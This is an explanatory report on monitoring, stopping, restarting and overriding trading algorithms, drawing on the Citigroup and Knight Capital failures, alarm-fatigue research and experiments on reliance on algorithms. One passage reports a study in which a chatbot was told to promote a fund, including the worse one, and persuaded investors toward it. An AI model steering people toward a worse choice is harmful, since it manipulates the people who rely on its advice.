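Citigroup lost $2.7 million in May 2018 because staff sent a rejected purchase order back to the exchange without the matching sale. They were handling alerts one after another, regardless of size, on a screen that did not link the two orders. The purchase was for one and a half times the number of shares traded on an average day and had no price limit, so sending it without the sale was likely to move the price.

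If the staff had left both rejected orders alone, the client's transfer would have been late, but the bank would not have pushed up the closing price. The loss occurred because the staff acted on one alert without checking whether it was related to another.

Ranking by value would probably have helped, because the two orders were the same size and would have appeared close together. But the purchase could still have entered the auction alone if its alert had arrived first and the auction was about to close. Grouping would have addressed the mistake more directly by showing that the orders depended on each other. A higher threshold would at best have removed some of the other alerts on the screen.

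Citigroup's own review called for ranking alerts by value and giving priority to those that staff had to resolve before an auction. The bank also stopped traders from sending orders without a price limit unless a senior desk head approved, and promised to train desks to tell each other about large orders. It changed the trading software to check each order against the exchange's size limit before sending it. This was probably the most useful change, since staff don't have to notice a rejection if the order is already within the limit.

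### Evidence from trading floors

The evidence from trading consists mainly of enforcement cases and supervisory reviews. Because regulators investigate failures, cases like Citigroup's can't show how often staff handle alerts well. They also don't measure how much more slowly a trader responds after a hundred false alerts or four hours at a screen. Firms have to rely on research from psychology, medicine and aviation to estimate those effects.

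### Research on sustained attention

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews more than 75 years of research on people who watch for occasional signals. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, published from 1948 onward, people detected fewer brief signals as the task went on, and the decline was clear after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

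Psychologists still disagree about the cause of this decline. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, or more reluctant to report one, or they may simply stop looking for a while. The second explanation fits the idea that people begin by expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. In their September 2026 editorial, *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek called the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but its explanation a central open question. The cause matters for a trading desk because a clearer display might help people tell signals from the background but would do little for someone who has learned that reporting is almost never necessary.

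The laboratory figures do not carry over directly to a trading desk, because several classic experiments used about 30 signals an hour, while a desk may go weeks without a serious fault. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, targets made up between 2% and 36% of the displays, and people were worse at detecting them when they were rarer. Even 2% is 400 times the share of faulty orders in the example above, which suggests that someone looking for a fault among raw orders would do worse than the volunteers did. Unlike a brief flash, though, an alert can stay on the screen until someone deals with it, so a lapse of attention delays the response but does not lose the signal.

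### Alarm fatigue in hospitals and control rooms

Alarm fatigue occurs when people who hear too many unimportant alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. The closest figures to those in the trading example come from hospitals. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and reports that over 80% of alarms need no clinical action.

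Christopher Bonafide and colleagues studied 38 nurses and 100 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, using time-stamped monitor records and 551 hours of video. Becker's Hospital Review reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms required action, or one in 235. The nurses therefore faced an even lower share of real alarms than the operator with 101 alerts. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took 5.5 minutes to respond when there had been no previous alarm and 10.7 minutes when there had been one. Each hour of a shift added 15% to the response time, which would triple it over eight hours if the increases compound.

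Fatigue may not explain all of this. The nurses responded to alarms for a potentially lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes, so they were also choosing which alarms could wait. Because the researchers observed ordinary work instead of assigning nurses different numbers of alarms, other differences between patients or shifts could have contributed.

Such choices can protect the most serious alarms when there are many. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the typical high-severity response by one second, while fewer than five extra alarms an hour slowed the typical low-severity response by the same amount. Ranking therefore seems to shift the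 delay onto the lowest-ranked alarms, which is good only if the ranking is right. These response times also don't show whether staff understood the alarms they confirmed.

An aid that helps people sort alarms can also speed up their response. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses took a median of 3.3 minutes to respond to alarms that needed action when they had a smartwatch designed to help sort them, compared with 8.1 minutes without it.

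Evidence from air traffic control suggests that frequent false alarms do not necessarily slow responses. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Although 47% were false, controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared. However, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) surveyed 26 controllers and found that 73% said false alerts increased their workload and 38% said false alerts reduced their awareness of the situation.

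The hospital and aviation results differ partly because air traffic controllers watch the aircraft themselves, so the alert is a second source of information. The nurses in the Philadelphia study were outside the patient's room when the researchers timed their response, so they depended much more on the alarm. Also, about half of the controllers' alerts were real, compared with fewer than one in 200 of the nurses' alarms.

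A trader following a few parent orders is more like the controller, because they know the plan and can see the order drifting away from it. An independent monitor who covers several desks and learns of trouble mainly from alerts is more like the nurse, so a high rate of false alerts does more harm to their work. The hospital findings probably apply to such monitors in direction, but the response times do not, because a monitor sits at the screen instead of walking to a patient and can dismiss an alert with one click.

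The research on attention supports regular breaks for anyone whose main job is to watch a quiet screen. But switching people every half hour would mean 16 handovers in London's trading day, and each could cause confusion. Two people with overlapping shifts could take short breaks in turn, so that someone who already knows the open alerts is always watching.

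## Stopping a faulty system and restarting it

Someone who recognises a real fault has to decide how much trading to stop. Stopping too little lets the fault continue, while stopping too much interrupts trades that are working properly and can leave the firm with positions it never planned to hold.

### Four ways to stop

Suppose a bank has sold $3 million of a currency to a client, and an algorithm is buying the same amount to cover the sale. It has bought $1.2 million and has orders for another $300,000 waiting in the market when its operator sees it behaving oddly.

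The mildest option is to pause the algorithm, which stops it from sending new orders and can be quickly reversed. But some systems leave waiting orders in place during a pause, so the bank may still buy $300,000 of currency through software it no longer trusts.

Cancelling the algorithm's orders removes those too. The hedge is then only 40% complete, and the bank loses $18,000 for every 1% rise in the currency. Waiting orders can still fill until the market confirms the cancellation, so the uncovered amount could at first be anywhere from $1.5 million to $1.8 million.

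Article 12 of RTS 6, as given in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues, including its clients' orders. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so it can cancel one desk's orders and leave the rest in place. If it cancels everything, the algorithms that were working properly are also left with half-finished hedges, clients lose their orders, and the firm may break a commitment to keep quoting prices.

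ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) says firms can combine switches with procedures instead of using one button for all their systems, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset, immediately. ESMA also expects a firm that uses an outside provider's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the provider's consent. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to delete a firm's orders on request when the firm's own systems cannot.

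Article 12 covers only orders that the firm has already sent, but a faulty algorithm can send more a moment later. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018) uses "kill-switch" more broadly, for controls that stop trading or block a user's access until a person restarts it. An operator needs to know whether a button on the screen cancels orders already sent or stops further trading.

Closing the positions is the most forceful choice because it means trading more. The bank's trader could buy the missing $1.8 million by hand, which would end the exposure at whatever price the market offers. Selling a large unwanted position quickly pushes the price down. If the firm's records are wrong, the sale may also create a new position in the opposite direction, so checking the records first is usually better. When prices are moving fast, the trader can close the part of the position they are sure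 of and check the rest.

### How much suspicion is enough

An operator should stop a system when

p × L > C

Stopping the system is justified when pL > C, where p is the probability that the system is faulty, L is the loss that stopping now would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of stopping. If L is $2 million and C is $40,000, a stop is justified when p is above 2%. L includes only future losses, since stopping cannot recover money already lost. C includes missed trades and the risk on unfinished hedges.

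Milder stops cost less, so a supervisor can justify them with less suspicion that the system is faulty. The costs in this table are invented, and each row assumes that the stop would prevent the whole $2 million loss.

| Action | Cost of stopping | Suspicion needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pause one algorithm | $2,000 | 0.1% |
| Cancel its orders | $10,000 | 0.5% |
| Cancel all of one desk's orders | $40,000 | 2% |
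| Cancel all of the firm's orders | $400,000 | 20% |

The operator should choose the mildest action that would end the fault. A pause is not enough if the damage comes from orders already in the market.

The probability is the hardest number to estimate, but operators can start from the record of past alerts. In the earlier example of a desk with about 101 alerts a day, 0.94% of the alerts were real. With $2 million at stake, one such alert justifies pausing the algorithm or cancelling its orders, but not stopping the desk. The operator might then see a second, independent sign of a fault, such as a position nobody can explain. If that sign is ten times as likely with a fault as without one, the probability rises to 8.7%, well above the 2% needed to justify stopping the desk.

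The rule compares stopping with carrying on regardless. A third option is to let the system run while someone checks it. If the check gives a clear answer, the longest one worth waiting for is:

time = (1 − p) × C ÷ (p × r)

where r is the loss per minute while a real fault continues. With a 10% suspicion, a $40,000 cost of stopping and a fault that loses $50,000 a minute, a check of up to seven minutes makes sense. If the fault loses $10 million a minute, the limit is about two seconds, which is too short for any check by a person. Knight Capital lost money at about that rate.

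### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, both for itself and for its customers. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received parent orders and sent child orders to the market. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted filled shares and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything started it.

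In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to begin on 1 August. Knight's new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody else checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. An order with the flag would run the new code on seven servers and start Power Peg on the eighth.

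The first signs were automatic emails that an internal system began sending to staff at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. They named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. A separate group of orders, meant for early trading, had triggered them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who had followed up the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server.

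After the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly while the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but the router did not receive this information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. This averaged nearly 1,500 executions a second and about 19,000 for each customer order.

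As soon as the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had not linked the account's $2 million limit to any control that could block orders. The main risk screen, PMON, had no link to order entry either. It produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know them already. When trading was heavy, it lagged and gave inaccurate figures. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

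Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault, and the router stayed connected to the market while they looked. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The SEC found that this made the problem worse. Customer orders were still arriving with the flag, and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC did not report when the team removed the code or how many orders this affected, so its findings do not show how much of the loss the removal caused.

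Reverting to the previous version was a reasonable guess, because the new code seemed the likely cause and reverting is a common way to fix a bad release. But the old version had been safe only because no orders carried the flag. If the team had disconnected the router first, it would not have sent any orders to the market when they made the same mistake.

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Its loss of more than $460 million exceeded the $350 million difference between the two, so someone who looked only at net exposure would have badly underestimated the danger. Other investors were also affected, since the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the Market Access Rule.

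### Why people wait

Knight's staff noticed the positions early, but they had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on this. Without it, they had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while weighing the consequences of cutting off customers.

Under the stopping rule, the staff did not need to diagnose the fault before disconnecting the router. Suppose disconnecting it would have cost $5 million and they expected to lose only $50 million if the fault was real. A 10% chance of a real fault would have been enough to justify disconnecting it, and a multi-billion-dollar position that nobody could explain surely justified a higher estimate than that.

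Correct decisions to stop a system usually look like mistakes afterwards. If a stop costs $40,000 and a real fault would cost $2 million, an operator who stops the system 50 times, each time on a 2% chance of a fault, will break even on average. But about 49 of those stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. The desk can see what each of them cost and who ordered it, while the loss that the other stop prevented never appears in any account. If managers judge each stop by its result, operators will learn to wait until they are nearly certain of a fault.

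Asking for approval adds delay. During Citigroup's router fault in May 2021, a year before its mistaken basket order, an IT team asked the execution desk for approval before cancelling the parent order. People may also keep trying to repair a system because each new fix seems only a minute from working.

These explanations fit the cases and the arithmetic, but neither the SEC nor the UK regulators measured how much each one contributed. The practical remedy is to agree beforehand on what will trigger a stop. A firm could decide, for example, that if unmatched trades exceed $10 million and nobody can explain them within 30 seconds, whoever is watching disconnects the router. The PRA expects the written kill-switch procedure to set out what to consider when deciding whether to stop or restart. Managers should then judge a stop by whether the operator followed the procedure, even if there turns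 out to have been no fault.

### When software should stop itself

Even an operator who met a 30-second deadline would have stopped Knight's router too late. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so roughly $74 million would have built up by then. At that pace, the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the router within about a second if Knight had linked the limit to order entry.

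Automatic stops work best when software can recognise a fault by counting. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If customers have asked for 10,000 shares and the router has bought 20,000, something is wrong whatever the market is doing. Knight already had automatic shutdowns, triggered by profit and loss limits, for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had no procedure for halting its router, SMARS, when it behaved abnormally.

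A loss limit is less reliable than a count. It triggers only after the firm has lost money, and a wrong price can trigger it when the firm has lost nothing. It can also stop a hedging algorithm during a sharp market move, when the firm most needs the hedge. The firm could design the stop to block only orders that increase exposure, but the software then needs an accurate record of the firm's positions, and a fault may have corrupted that record. In ambiguous cases like these, it is often better for software to pause the algorithm and for a person to decide what to do with the hedge.

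The PRA expects firms to have both manual and automatic kill switches, and to require a person to restart trading after either is used. It also expects firms to specify what happens to outstanding orders.

Regulators are considering stops that would affect more than one firm. Breeden raised the subject in her June 2026 speech on AI agents. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, the Bank is exploring market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that could halt trading if faulty AI systems threatened financial stability. One concern is that agents may respond to the same trigger in similar ways and amplify a price move. Banking Exchange instead describes switches that would let firms halt their own AI-driven activity. These would add less to the existing rules, because RTS 6 already requires firms to be able to shut down their algorithms.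 A market-wide halt could contain a fault that no single firm can see, but it would also leave many firms with unfinished hedges at once, and they might all rush to complete them when trading resumed.

### From the stop to the restart

After a stop, staff should first confirm that no new orders are leaving the firm, and then check what the firm owns. Suppose the pension fund's trader cancels its order for 100,000 shares when the screen shows 60,000 filled, but another 4,000 trade before the cancellation takes effect. If the trader restarts the algorithm to buy the 40,000 shares that seem to remain, the fund will end up with 104,000.

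If a firm's records differ from the exchange's, staff should rely on the exchange's. Article 17 of the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms to compare their own trading logs with information from exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, and to do so in real time where that information is available in real time. Staff need to compare open orders as well as fills, because an overlooked order can still trade after the restart.

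Private customers face the same uncertainty when a broker's systems fail. On 29 October 2026, some orders at IG Securities in Japan filled at unintended prices or were delayed for about two hours, according to LeapRate's *IG Securities Japan Order Fill Problem* (2026). By 2 November the company had not said who was affected. The incident is not clear evidence that the company failed to stop a faulty algorithm, because an outage or a bad price feed could just as easily cause these problems. Whatever the cause, a customer who assumes that a delayed order has failed and resends it may buy twice.

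Once the firm knows its positions, someone has to manage them while the algorithm is off. Article 14 requires firms to plan for this and to be able to shut a system down without creating disorderly trading. In the currency example, a trader might buy the remaining $1.8 million by hand, with the usual limits still in place.

Once the system has stopped, investigators can look for the cause with less time pressure. RTS 6 requires firms to record when each material software change was made, what it was, and who made and approved it, so investigators can check whether a recent change caused the fault. They should reproduce the fault in a test system before changing the live one. They should also test old code before returning to it, since the data and orders around it may have changed, as Knight discovered. Article 11 requires a designated person to review any proposed material change to the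 live system beforehand, which can include removing a release.

Finding the technician's mistake would explain why Knight's eighth server had the wrong code, but not why the router could buy far more shares than customers had ordered. The firm should correct both problems before it restarts, or a different coding error could cause the same kind of loss.

The restart should begin with trades small enough that another failure would lose little money. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, Article 8 requires it to set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the strategy's positions, and the number of venues. A firm could restart with one stock, one exchange and a position limit of $20,000, compare every fill with the exchange's record, and raise the limits in steps. In its 2025 review, the FCA found trading firms using small, closely watched pilot trades to test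 algorithms in the live market.

Restarting on a small scale helps only if the test includes the conditions that caused the fault. Knight had installed its code in stages over several days, but the programme that used the flag did not begin until 1 August. Orders without the flag could have run correctly on all eight servers. After the repair, a useful pilot would have sent one small flagged order through each server.

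Fewer people should be able to restart a system than to stop it. Anyone who watches the system should be able to pause it, because a needless pause usually costs little. The PRA expects the written procedure to name the people who may restart trading. RTS 6 requires a person designated by senior management to authorise any substantial update to an algorithm, so a restart may need two approvals if the repair changed the code. It also seems wise to require the independent monitor's agreement, since the trader loses business while the system is off and may be tempted to restart it too soon.

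### Rehearsing a stop

RTS 6 requires firms to review and test their arrangements for disruptions every year, including those for shutting down an algorithm and managing its outstanding orders and positions. Firms must also test whether their systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests must not affect live trading. The PRA expects firms to check whether the kill switch works and how quickly.

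A realistic rehearsal includes the operator who would have to stop the system. In a test system, the organiser starts a loop that sends ten $50,000 orders a second, without telling the operator when it will begin. If the alert takes five seconds to appear, the operator takes 40 seconds to decide, and the software takes three seconds to stop the orders, the loop sends $24 million of orders in total. Halving the software's time would prevent $750,000 of unwanted orders, while halving the operator's would prevent $10 million. A firm with these results should improve its instructions to operators before it buys faster software for stopping orders.

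Later rehearsals can add problems that occur in real incidents, such as the usual operator being away, the position screen lagging by a minute, or the firm's own cancel button failing so that someone has to contact the exchange. Staff should continue each drill past the last cancellation to compare records and restart the system, since these steps are much of the work. The same exercises can be used in simulation training for individual operators.

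The firm also has to make sure that its live systems stop using test data when a rehearsal ends. In October 2011, ten months before its larger failure, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning one of its market-making desks was still generating live quotes from that data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist and changed the quoting system to stop after an execution. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

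## When to follow the model and when to override it

An operator stops a system when something seems to be broken. Much more often, the software is working as designed and the operator disagrees with it. For example, the model may place an order to buy 5,000 shares when the operator thinks the price is about to fall. Overriding the model means canceling, shrinking or reversing its order while the system keeps running.

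Over-reliance means following a system's output when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley call this misuse in *Humans and Automation*. Under-reliance, which psychologists often call algorithm aversion, means rejecting a model that is better than one's own judgement.

### Following the right calls

Asking traders how much they trust a model reveals little about how well they use it. Suppose a model makes 100 calls to buy or sell, and 80 are right. Three traders each follow 80 of the calls and do the opposite on the other 20.

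| Trader | Right calls followed | Wrong calls followed | Right decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92 |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |
| C | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 60 |

A trader who never overrode the model would have made 80 right decisions. Trader A does better because 16 of A's 20 overrides were on calls the model got wrong. Trader B overrides at random, and Trader C overrides only calls the model got right.

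If every call has the same amount at stake, overriding the model improves returns only when more than half of the overridden calls are wrong. Reaching that threshold takes much more skill when the model is wrong 20% of the time than when it is wrong 42% of the time, because overrides chosen at random would catch a wrong call only 20% of the time with the first model and 42% with the second.

### Evidence of over-reliance

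*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the standard review of over-reliance, attributes both complacency (checking an automated system too little) and automation bias (relying on a decision aid instead of looking for other evidence) to where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both novices and experts, and simple practice or training does not remove it. A trader watching thirty parent orders should therefore be more prone to it than one watching a single order, even if the first trader has more experience.

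Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether investors reject bad advice when arithmetic can expose it. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Each fund took a fixed commission from every payment and a percentage of the final balance, so the final balance was in proportion to:

(payment − commission) × (1 − percentage fee)

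Suppose fund A takes $1 from each payment and then 4% of the rest, while fund B takes $3 and then 1%. If an investor pays in $100 at a time, A leaves $99 × 0.96 = $95.04 of each payment and B leaves $97 × 0.99 = $96.03, so B is better whatever the market does. If the investor pays in $20 at a time, A is better.

Some participants could talk to a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, that the researchers had told to promote one of the funds. The share of people choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than without advice when the chatbot promoted that fund, and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. By these figures, the chatbot would have to promote the better fund about 55% of the time to do no harm on average. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. Human lay advisers working for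 a commission also swayed people, but less.

### Evidence of under-reliance

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In three, people used application data to forecast how well MBA students would do, and in the other two they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. In four of the studies, participants first saw the model's results, a person's, both or neither. Each participant then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

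People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model outperform the person, but the group was still among the least likely to choose the model. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's larger mistakes lowered confidence in that person in only one.

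Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

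The average was 0.45 when the number was attributed to an "algorithm" and 0.30 when the same number was attributed to "people". In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own.

Participants relied more on the algorithm's advice than on people's, but their estimates would have been more accurate had they relied on the algorithm even more. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect, though participants could not know that. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and moved 45% of the way toward the advice (a weight of 0.45) would end up at 152, still 12 pounds too low.

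Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 lay people and found that the professionals relied less on algorithmic advice, which made them less accurate.

### Experiments with investors

People resist algorithms less when the task is investing. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm, and found no sign of aversion. Participants cared about the returns and not much about whether a person or an algorithm earned them. In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) ran an artificial stock market for three weeks. Whether people adopted a trading algorithm depended mainly on how well they had done alone and how well the algorithm had done when trading for them. Over so short a time, the difference between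 those results may be mostly luck.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an AI's advice ends up in a portfolio. The researchers asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on the result. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI recommendation and could revise their choices. About 81% did, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, making about half of the suggested change. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations reached the final portfolios. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk, with no detectable gain in return for the risk taken.

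Moving halfway toward a model's forecast is a reasonable habit for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, since it limits the damage from terrible advice. But someone who gives every model the same weight relies too little on good models and too much on bad ones. Choi and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan and others in which the weight people put on an algorithm's forecast barely depended on how informative it was compared with their own.

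Explanations did not help here either. In the Korean experiment, a short written rationale made no detectable difference. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial with real clients of a French robo-adviser, in which charts explaining the recommended level of risk did not increase acceptance as expected.

### Overriding in practice

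There is little direct evidence on professionals who override trading models, presumably because firms keep their records private. In the closest field study, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built a model that advised on investing in personal loans. Advisers at a German savings bank had the final say over the model's advice, and they changed it significantly without lowering or clearly improving its average quality.

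Customers still followed the advice more closely when a human adviser worked with the AI. HEC Paris, a business school involved in the study, reports that among 137 customers, alignment with the advice was 15.5 percentage points higher than when it came from the AI alone. The effect was stronger for riskier investments. A follow-up experiment traced it mainly to emotional trust and found no evidence that people thought the advice was better. Customers gained in this case because the advice was good, but an adviser's name would probably make bad advice more persuasive too.

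In *Humans in charge of trading robots* (2024), Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues gave students simple trading robots to run alongside manual trading. Some students could halt a robot at any time, while others had to leave it running. Prices strayed about as far from the asset's true value in both versions as in sessions with no robots. Students who launched more robots earned more, but only among those who also kept trading by hand. This is a correlation, and skilled traders may have been better at both.

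Stock analysts are a better test of whether people know things a model does not. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* describes an AI analyst that learned from company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators, and predicted stock returns better than most human analysts. Human analysts still did better where institutional knowledge mattered, as with companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets. The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. According to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), the combination beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts, beat the AI alone in most years, and substantially reduced extreme errors. Because a statistical model set the weight of each human forecast, the result supports feeding human judgement into a model more than letting people overrule its output.

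Comparisons of whole hedge funds are cruder because they don't compare a model with the same model plus a trader's overrides. LeCompte's *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?* summarises a 2016 paper on 9,137 funds between 1996 and 2014. Among macro funds, which bet on broad economic trends, those that followed systematic rules earned 4.9% a year after fees and adjustment for risk, compared with 1.6% for those that relied on managers' discretion. Among equity funds, systematic ones earned 1.1% and discretionary ones 1.2%. *Man vs machine* (2017) discloses that Campbell Harvey, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, was an adviser to Man Group, which sells systematic funds. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, reports that systematic funds lagged after 2018 and did especially badly in the COVID-19 crisis, possibly because their models' data included no pandemic.

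### Why the findings seem to conflict

Whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes explains much of the difference between Dietvorst's results and Logg's. Logg's participants had not. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen any results also preferred the model or were roughly indifferent, so the two sets of findings are consistent for people who haven't seen a model fail. Traders see models fail every day, so Dietvorst's finding is more relevant to them.

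It doesn't explain why Germann and Merkle's investors, who cared about returns, showed no aversion. Perhaps people expect any investment to lose money sometimes but expect a formula for predicting grades to be right. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

Other features of the task also affect whether people choose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues paid one group for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the right answer and another for forecasts within 5. The group with the easier target was more confident in its own forecasts and chose the model less often. People are also less willing to use algorithms when a decision raises moral questions. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred human fund managers for investments with moral undertones.

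The stakes were low in all the laboratory experiments. Dietvorst's student participants could earn at most $10 extra, while a trader may risk a bonus or a job. A trader who overrides the firm's model and loses may also get more blame than one who follows it and loses, which would encourage traders to over-rely on the model even if they privately distrust it. We can't tell from the experiments how strong that pressure is.

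Who chose the algorithm may also matter. Dietvorst's participants were more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves, so people seem to resist a model most when it would replace their own judgement. A trader who built or picked the model could instead trust it too much, because it partly reflects their own judgement.

Some of the variation probably comes from differences between people. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found people about equally divided when they had to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many shifted towards it, while many others kept their original preference.

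### Good and bad grounds for an override

A trader has good grounds to override the model when they have relevant information that is missing from its inputs. For example, a regulator might announce an investigation into a company at a press conference, while the model uses only prices and published accounts.

How much the news should count depends on how sure the model was. If its probabilities are calibrated, the trader can update them with:

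new odds of a rise = old odds × (chance of this news before a rise ÷ chance of this news before a fall)

Suppose a trader sees news that is half as likely before a rise as before a fall. If the model gives a 60% chance of a rise, the news lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.75, a 43% chance, and the trader should cancel the purchase if gains and losses are equal. If the model gives 80%, the odds drop from 4 to 2, a 67% chance, and the trader should let the purchase go ahead. Traders who put the same weight on every model will get one of these cases wrong. The calculation assumes that the model's forecast does not already reflect the news, for instance through a fall in the price.

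If a model's input data is wrong, its output isn't a meaningful probability that the trader can update. For example, when a company pays a dividend of £1 a share, its share price normally falls by about £1. If the data feed doesn't adjust for this, a model that buys after sharp falls will place a buy order even though the shares are no better value. The trader should cancel the order and have someone fix the feed.

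The model's probability is also unreliable when conditions fall outside its data. If a central bank has held its currency at a fixed rate for as long as the data go back, the model has no basis for forecasting the day the bank abandons that rate. The trader may not know what will happen either, so cutting the position makes more sense than betting the other way.

Discomfort after a loss is not a good reason to override the model. The model's data normally includes the price moves that caused the loss, and even a sound strategy has many bad weeks. A trader can ask whether they would have let the same order through after a winning week. If so, the override is a reaction to the loss. A long losing run may mean that the model has decayed, but that should be decided in a planned review of its forecasts rather than while handling the next order.

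### Keeping an override log

Traders tend to remember the overrides that saved money. A log corrects for this if the trader fills it in before the outcome is known, recording the model's order, what they did instead, the reason, and the date on which the firm will compare results. On that date someone calculates:

value of an override = profit after the override − profit the model would have made alone

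Both figures should be net of trading costs. Here is an invented log for one quarter, in which the firm compares results a week after each override.

| Reason in the log | Model left alone | After override | Value of override |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| News of an investigation the model had not read | −$40,000 | $0 | +$40,000 |
| Dividend missing from the price feed | −$12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| Emergency central bank meeting, order halved | +$10,000 | +$5,000 | −$5,000 |
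| Three losing days in a row | +$22,000 | $0 | −$22,000 |
| Three losing days in a row | −$6,000 | $0 | +$6,000 |
| Price "feels too high" | +$15,000 | $0 | −$15,000 |
| Bad week for the strategy | +$18,000 | $0 | −$18,000 |
| Total | +$7,000 | +$5,000 | −$2,000 |

The trader made $5,000 on these trades, while the model alone would have made $7,000. The reasons for the overrides matter more than the total. The three based on a specific fact gained $47,000 compared with following the model, and the four based on a feeling lost $49,000.

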